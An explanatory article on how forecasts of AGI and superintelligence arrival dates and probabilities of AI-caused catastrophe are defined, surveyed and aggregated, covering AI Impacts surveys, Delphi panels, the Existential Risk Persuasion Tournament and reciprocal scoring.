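# AI Risk Estimates and Forecasts of AGI and Superintelligence

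## What is being forecast, and what the probabilities mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish predicted dates for both, and many also publish a probability that such systems will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. These estimates come from surveys, forecasting tournaments, models that extend measured trends, and arguments that break the risk into steps. The predicted dates differ by decades, partly because people may use the same word for different events or quote different summaries of the same probability distribution.

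Forecasts of AI risk address three separate questions: when AI will first be able to do some particular thing, what will happen to research, jobs and power after that, and how likely an existential catastrophe is, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Forecasters call a probability distribution over arrival dates a timeline, and the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takeoff. A good model of one can be useless for the other. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper's model treats software engineering and research taste (the ability to choose good experiments) as a single skill, so its author offers it only as a guide to timelines.

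Even careful people easily conflate different forecasting questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known forecaster of early AGI. His colleague Eli Lifland charts Kokotajlo's "AGI medians" back to 2018 in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The entry for November 2020 is based on a remark about a "point of no return", the one for November 2023 on the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, and one for April 2025 on an intelligence explosion. These are different events, and a point of no return concerns who is in control rather than what AI can do. The chart is a fair reconstruction from old remarks, but the forecasts in it do not all answer the same question.

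### The milestones

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" is imprecise. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met the definition. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 report on AGI timelines, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence and asked for clearer milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight definitions in use. One compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and on that scale GPT-5 scored 57% in October 2025.

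Many forecasters therefore ask about narrower things.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Machines could fully take over every occupation |
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
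| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are terms from surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and 2116 for FAOL, which is defined by occupations. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours finds this gap hard to explain, since an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have imagined a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep for themselves, or they may not have thought carefully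 about the questions.

Definitions also change when other sources repeat them. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined HLMI as AI that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than the newer survey's definition, but in one passage Sarma and colleagues attach the older wording to the newer survey's results. 80,000 Hours writes "better or more cheaply" where the newer survey has "better and more cheaply".

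The AI Futures Project has changed its definition of a SAR. Its *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario, defined a SAR as an AI that could do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) relaxed this definition. A SAR now has to match a research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best person, without also being 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. A SAR date from early 2025 therefore refers to a different level of capability than one from 2026. The group's definition of superintelligence requires an AI to be "much better" than the best humans, which means that the gap between the AI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

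Cotra argues in another post for Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. She proposes three thresholds for any sector of the economy. A sector reaches adequacy when machines left alone can make at least some progress, parity when losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Farming, for example, has not reached even adequacy. Tractors and harvesters account for most of what a modern farm produces, but production would stop without people.

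Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used Cotra's idea of parity for his forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). As of March 2026, his median for parity in AI research and development was early 2031. His median for parity in everything needed to maintain the AI supply chain and win wars, including factories and mines, was late 2034. Cotra's medians for roughly comparable milestones were early 2030 and mid-2032.

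Forecasters would still disagree if the definitions were better. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed one milestone, an AI population that could sustain itself without people. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median was fifty years.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even when the milestone is fixed, its "arrival" is ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when the system will exist, while economists usually forecast when it will affect the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until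 2045 may therefore both be right.

The delay between these stages also has to be forecast, and the historical evidence is mixed. Productivity in American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A capable enough AI might speed up its own deployment, while legal or strategic constraints could keep a finished system inside the company for some time. Which date matters depends on the decision being made, since a dangerous capability can do harm before anyone sells it, while a retraining programme can wait for some evidence from the labour market.

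I don't think the wording supports using this distinction to explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Sarma and colleagues do use it that way, writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

The question was when all occupations would become "fully automatable", meaning that machines could do them, whether or not employers had adopted the machines.

### Median, mode and mean

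A timeline is nearly always lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could take another century, so the probability curve has a long tail to the right. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The mean is the average of the possible dates, each weighted by its probability. The three coincide on a bell curve, but on a typical timeline the mode comes first, then the median, then the mean.

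Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile and more than fifty years before the 90th. A crude average of the three dates, weighted 30%, 40% and 30%, puts the mean near 2047. Lee gave self-sufficient AI a 10 or 20% chance of never happening, so his forecast has a median but no finite mean date. This is one reason forecasters mostly quote medians.

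People often confuse these summaries, and the most famous example is the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title as the date by which the authors expected AGI. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when drafting began in January 2024. Lifland was still relaxed about the distinction in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), where he said the authors had tried to write down what was most likely, "whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

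The difference between the mode and the median mattered once the forecasts changed. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, and several newspapers reported a delay by comparing the old mode with newer medians or median-based model results. In his case, starting from the mode makes the delay look a year longer.

The gap between the median dates for two milestones can differ from the median time between them. Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and for TED-AI were about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them, if parity came before 2035, was only about 1.75 years. To see how this can happen, suppose a first milestone takes one year with probability 60% and ten years with probability 40%, and the step from there to a second milestone has the same odds, independently. Each step has a median of one year, but the chance that both take one year is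 only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the median for reaching the second milestone is eleven years, with one step taking one year and the other ten. The medians for the two milestones are therefore ten years apart, even though the median wait between them is one year. Greenblatt's two figures also differ because he expects progress after parity to be faster if parity comes early.

A timeline can also depend on a condition that people omit when they quote it. The AI Futures Project admitted in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed governments would not. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects regulation to slow development would therefore expect AGI to arrive later than those dates.

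### What a probability means here

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance is stating a degree of belief. One way to interpret this is that the forecaster thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then. For dice or car accidents, a probability can instead be read as the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar trials, but the 2030s can't be repeated. Degrees of belief must still obey the rules of probability, and they can be checked against frequencies across many forecasts, because about 60% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 60% likely should happen. Whether anyone can justify such a number for an event without precedent is a separate dispute.

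Computer models can make beliefs look like observed frequencies. In 38% of the simulations that the AI Futures Project ran with Lifland's estimates, AI progress after full research automation kept accelerating through better research taste alone. The 38% is a frequency among simulations whose inputs were drawn from the modellers' own assumptions, many of which they describe as intuitive guesses.

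Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the process itself, as with a coin still in the air. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about something already settled, as with a coin that has landed under someone's hand. Either coin has a 50% probability of heads, but only the second coin's result can be learned by looking. Uncertainty about whether present methods can be scaled up to AGI is mostly epistemic, while uncertainty about whether a war will interrupt the supply of chips is more aleatoric.

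The difference matters because the same headline number can respond very differently to news. Say Ann is sure that ten companies will each launch a superhuman system and that each launch carries an independent 1% chance of disaster. Her total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Ben also says 9.6%, but his number is the chance that current safety methods simply don't work, in which case the very first launch ends in disaster. The first launch goes fine. Ann's remaining risk is 8.6%, and Ben's is zero. (All of these numbers are invented, and real forecasters hold some mixture of the two views.)

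### What "doom" refers to

P(doom), a person's stated probability of existential catastrophe from AI, often comes with no definition, deadline or condition, so someone could give several different figures without changing her beliefs. Another invented forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 60% chance by 2100. If it arrives, she sees a 5% chance of human extinction and a 15% chance of a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Assuming that any catastrophe follows quickly, she could give her P(doom) as 3% for extinction by 2100 (0.6 × 5%), 5% for existential catastrophe by 2040, 12% for existential catastrophe by 2100, or 20% for existential catastrophe if superintelligence is built.

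Timelines and risk are connected by a formula. For a deadline T,

$$P(\text{catastrophe by }T)=\sum_{t\le T}P(\text{arrival in }t)\times P(\text{catastrophe by }T\mid \text{arrival in }t)$$

The total risk is the chance that the AI arrives in a given year multiplied by the risk if it arrives then, added up over all the years in which it might arrive. Suppose the risk is 20% if arrival is early and 5% if it is late, and that arrival before the deadline is certain. With an even chance of early arrival, the total risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%. With a one-in-five chance, it is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%, even though AI is equally dangerous at any given date in both calculations. Each ten percentage points of probability moved from early to late arrival lowers the total risk by 1.5 percentage points.

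Both factors in the formula must refer to the same milestone, so a forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive cannot be combined with a risk estimate that assumes superintelligence. The formula also leaves out catastrophes that happen without the milestone, and including them requires another term. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology may come before AI meets any definition of AGI.

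The usual reason for thinking early arrival is riskier is that people would have had less time to prepare. The AI Futures Project's simulations suggest another reason, that early arrival goes with faster takeoff. The feedback from research taste was at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model in about 17% of all runs, compared with 35% of the runs that reached superhuman coding in 2027. Kokotajlo, however, doubts this correlation in his own group's model. He points out that if AGI takes decades, far more computing power will have accumulated by the time someone finds the method that works, so takeoff could be extremely fast.

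## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers for forecasts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using almost the same questions each time. Statements about what "AI researchers" expect, including the median dates for HLMI and FAOL, usually come from these surveys.

### From invitation to headline

For the 2023 round, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues and found email addresses for 92% of them. About 18,500 of the addresses worked. AI Impacts first tried the survey on two random samples of about a thousand people each, offering money to only one of them. After comparing the response rates, it offered everybody $50. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

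Each respondent got a random selection of the questions, so some were asked about HLMI and others about FAOL. Respondents were also randomly assigned one of two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). Both versions produce three points on a curve of probability over time, and a perfectly consistent person would draw the same curve in both.

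To estimate a probability for every year, AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve defined by two numbers, to the three points in each reply. It then averaged everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. The average curve for HLMI, from 1,714 replies, crosses 50% in 2047, and the one for FAOL, from 774 replies, crosses it in 2116. Neither date is the median answer to any question in the survey.

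In 2022 the same procedure gave 2060 and 2164. The HLMI date therefore fell by 13 years in about a year, which is a large drop, though AI Impacts had also widened its pool from two venues to six. The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and respondents' forecasts for mathematics were far too late.

### Which choices move the date

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the raw 2023 replies with different analytical choices. Even before any curve is fitted, the replies differ depending on how the question was asked. Respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median of 20 years. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given date, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, about two decades later than in the first group.

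The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible curves that pass through every point. Gamma curves do sometimes misrepresent individual respondents badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%.

Taking the mean of the predicted years doesn't give a useful summary, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for the 50% date of FAOL was about 784,000 years. AI Impacts avoids this problem by averaging probabilities instead. Adamczewski used the median probability in each year, which makes the group look more certain because the curve starts rising later and finishes sooner. He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, reasoning that both questions are about automating all human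 work.

| Analysis | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' method, tasks (HLMI) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| AI Impacts' method, occupations (FAOL) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for the FAOL median, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The published dates for tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) are 69 years apart, a larger difference than any of the statistical choices makes. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely, so most readers have seen only the earlier date. His own estimate, which merges the two questions, has a median of 2073. He has moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, but very low confidence that the median is. He would prefer that people quote two points, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead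 of a single year.

Researchers also disagree widely, which a single forecast year doesn't show. On the merged forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. For FAOL by 2100, one large group of respondents gave a probability near 0% and another gave one near 100%. The 2116 date comes from averaging these two groups, and very few people in either hold that view.

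How the forecasts change between survey rounds may be more informative than any of the dates, because the wording of the questions stays fixed. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the dates kept moving earlier in the 2024 survey. By December 2026, even those replies are about two years old.

### The extinction question

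AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

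The second row should show a lower probability than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a specific mechanism appears to have made the outcome seem more likely.

For a fourth question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%. The assumption that HLMI exists and the looser description of the outcome should, if anything, have raised the estimates, but dividing the probability among five options probably lowered them.

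On the first wording, which 1,321 people answered, the mean of 16.2% is well above the median of 5% because a minority gave very high estimates. If ten hypothetical researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, for example, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the two highest answers supplying about three quarters of the total. Halving those two answers, or doubling them with a cap of 100%, would leave the median at 5%. The median describes a typical respondent, and the mean is the chance of catastrophe for someone who considers each respondent equally likely to be right, but neither describes a consensus. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the survey, that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

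Respondents' median estimate was a 10% chance of superintelligence, described as machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within thirty years.

### Who replies

Only 15% of the researchers with working addresses responded, and they may be unusually worried about AI. About 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. In the discussion of a forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that if such people were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, they would make up only about 20% of all researchers. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the framing of the questions and to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a major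 cause.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction first came up on the third page, and many of them had probably left by then. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end. Grace also argues that a 15% response rate is respectable for a mailing of this size, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% but which predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

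Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it, so the 5% figure is probably not due to committed safety researchers being more likely to respond.

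A milder bias could still mean that the true median is below 5%. On the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 57.8% of respondents answered 5% or more. If researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest (57.8 ÷ 42.2), they would make up only half of the profession, and any stronger bias would put the true median below 5%. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, 48% answered 5% or more, so that group's median is below 5%.

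Sceptics declining to reply probably wouldn't be enough to bring the median below 5%. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, a figure she thinks is too high. If it is right, all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, then the share answering 5% or more falls from 57.8% to about 53%, and the median stays at 5% or above. Some known biases would instead make the risk estimates too low. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the dates may also be biased because surveys over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

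This evidence is compatible with a true median of 2% or 3%. But for the profession to overwhelmingly consider the risk negligible, the bias in who replied would have to be much larger than anything Grace found. She describes the numbers as rough estimates, useful mainly for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Other surveys of researchers

A larger survey by a team at University College London found less concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses of over 4,000 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of them thought that AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and summarised the answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential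 threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, an article for Responsible AI UK.

Grace points out that this survey had a response rate of 4%, but its results needn't conflict with those of her AI Impacts survey. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance, expect AI to do more good than harm, and name something else as their main worry. On average, AI Impacts' respondents gave good long-run outcomes a 52% chance and bad ones 27%. When they rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information most often caused substantial or extreme concern, at 86%. An open question about worries shows what is on people's minds, but it doesn't measure how likely they think an improbable outcome is.

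*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. Opinion may have shifted considerably, but this comparison is weak evidence of a shift because the surveys used different samples and wordings. AI Impacts asked which speed over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and did not offer stopping as an answer. Wording can affect results substantially, as shown by the 69-year difference between the answers to two questions about automating all work.

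### A panel that sees its own answers

In a Delphi study, unlike an ordinary survey, experts read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to weapons, the experts distributed probability across a five-point severity scale for the five years to late 2030.

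The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, got 16.6%. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%.

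"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, so these numbers are less alarming than they look beside a 5% chance of extinction with no deadline. The first two thresholds differ greatly in severity, since treating them as equal values a life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds might not be equivalent and that some experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easy to quantify. An expert could give a high figure because they expect an enormously expensive cyberattack by 2030, while thinking human extinction nearly impossible.

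The 24 probabilities also can't be added up, because the categories overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The published figures are means, so a few very high estimates can raise them, as they did with the 16.2% figure. The study is more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating how likely each one is.

### Asking the models

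In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' first extinction question, word for word. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). For the 1,321 human researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

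The agreement among the 241 language models is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their answers independently. The models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include AI Impacts' question and its published results, and their developers then train them further in how to answer. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

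Simple copying doesn't explain some of the findings. The models' 10% is neither the median nor the mean of researchers' answers to the same wording. It equals the researchers' median for the loss-of-control wording, and the models named loss of control as the cause in 88% of answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates. Kauk's fitted estimate rises from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest. The more capable models may understand something about AI that the others miss, or they may have absorbed more of the writing by people who worry about it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Longer reasoning, which might have revealed some independent thought, barely changed the estimates.

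Kauk suggests a better test would be to leave published estimates out of a model's training text and see whether it still gives the same answer. Until somebody does that, the 10% figure should hardly change the views of anyone who already knows what human researchers think. The figure is still worth knowing because millions of people ask chatbots such questions and may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

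### Figures that people volunteer

Many of the best-known estimates do not come from surveys. In October 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote in TIME's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, "I believe there's about a 50% chance we all die" from smarter-than-human AI. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

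Nanda's figure is unremarkable next to the 2023 survey, in which about four in ten respondents gave a similar outcome a probability of 10% or more. Irving's is high but within the middle 90% of researchers' answers. Both men were estimating the risk of extinction, whereas the survey question also included permanent disempowerment, so their answers to it would have to be at least as high.

Volunteered figures don't show how common such views are, because researchers who put the risk at 0.1% have little reason to write essays about it, and editors have little reason to publish them. Self-selection can have a very large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nearly the same extinction question that AI researchers had been asked. Before the talk, the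 median answer of the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers. (The Harvard version told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may account for some of the difference.) Hand-picking experts raises a similar problem. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of their reasons are worth reading, but the interviews are poor evidence about the thousands of researchers who publish at the big conferences.

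Irving and Nanda have an advantage over the average survey respondent because they work on AI safety and can defend their numbers in public. The average respondent spent about 15 minutes on AI Impacts' whole questionnaire and may never have thought about extinction before. But anyone who uses a volunteered figure as evidence needs to examine the argument behind it, because the number of prominent people who have said something similar mostly reflects who chose to speak.

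## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Respondents to AI Impacts' survey faced no penalty for careless answers. Organisers of forecasting tournaments pay people for accuracy, ask them to write out their reasons, and have them debate before they settle on a number. Some expert panels also ask the same people the same question again months later, so a different answer means they have changed their minds.

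### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people whose past forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, had been unusually accurate, and 80 experts, 32 of whom worked on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good predictions that everyone could agree on.

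Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage they could read another team's arguments. Each team wrote up its main reasons for high and low estimates, and the organisers offered prize money for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI experts disagreed widely, with quartiles of 0.25% and 12%, so at least a quarter of them gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster.

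The tournament counted an outcome as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Several teams argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down isolated tribes, and one pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. The low extinction estimates therefore partly reflect how hard it would be to kill the most isolated people. Superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction. Unlike AI Impacts' survey, the tournament had no question about permanent disempowerment.

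Different timelines explain only some of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

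A separate survey of the public gives one reason for caution about all these small percentages. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Experts who had already thought about the subject were probably harder to sway, but nobody ran the same test on them. The tournament's background reading also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

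### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and a prize payable in 2100 would motivate few people. So for questions beyond 2030, the organisers used a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021). In the basic version, an organiser splits good forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

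This can reward honesty under certain conditions. In the paper's model, a forecaster chooses a forecast *f* and an amount of effort *e* to maximise

$$U=-\alpha(f-\theta)^2-\pi(f-\bar f)^2-C(e)$$

where θ is the true answer, f̄ is the other forecasters' average, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say:

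$$f=\frac{\alpha E[\theta]+\pi E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

If a forecaster thinks the others have also looked honestly at unbiased evidence, her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about their forecasts, so she may as well report what she believes. A larger prize gives her more reason to do research, because research brings her forecast closer to those of others who have done theirs.

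Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out that forecasters could also succeed by all making the same low-effort guess. Their argument against this requires at least one forecaster whom everyone knows to be hard-working, and a shared belief that hard work leads people to the same answer. The second assumption plainly fails for AI risk. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best forecast is then (10 + 3 × 1) ÷ 4 = 3.25%, which nobody believes. The tournament avoided this by asking people for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the superforecasters and experts would say. People can then give their own estimates honestly, but the reciprocal score doesn't directly reward them for doing so.

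The method does seem to make people try. In an experiment with 1,284 online participants, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked for forecasts of ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. Some participants could win $100 for accuracy, some for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and some only by lottery. On central forecasts, those paid for closeness were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups beat the lottery group. On the full range of each forecast, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, paying for accuracy worked slightly better. However, superforecasters are known to be good at questions like these, so trying to match their answers is much the same as trying to be accurate, and nobody knows whether that also holds for questions about 2100.

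In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' answers also gave lower risks. The fifth of superforecasters who did best on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts on this measure came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so a high score may partly reflect how well someone knows the other members rather than better judgment about risk.

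### Why the two sides did not converge

Few participants changed their minds after four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially where no result would embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. But the first finding can be explained without bias, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it is much smarter than people should give an ordinary forecast for 2024 and an alarming one for 2100.

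The tournament was also a poor test of persuasion. The organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, and many participants were tired by the time superforecasters met experts. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be correct. The experts were an unusual sample too, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the results so far do not show which group to believe.

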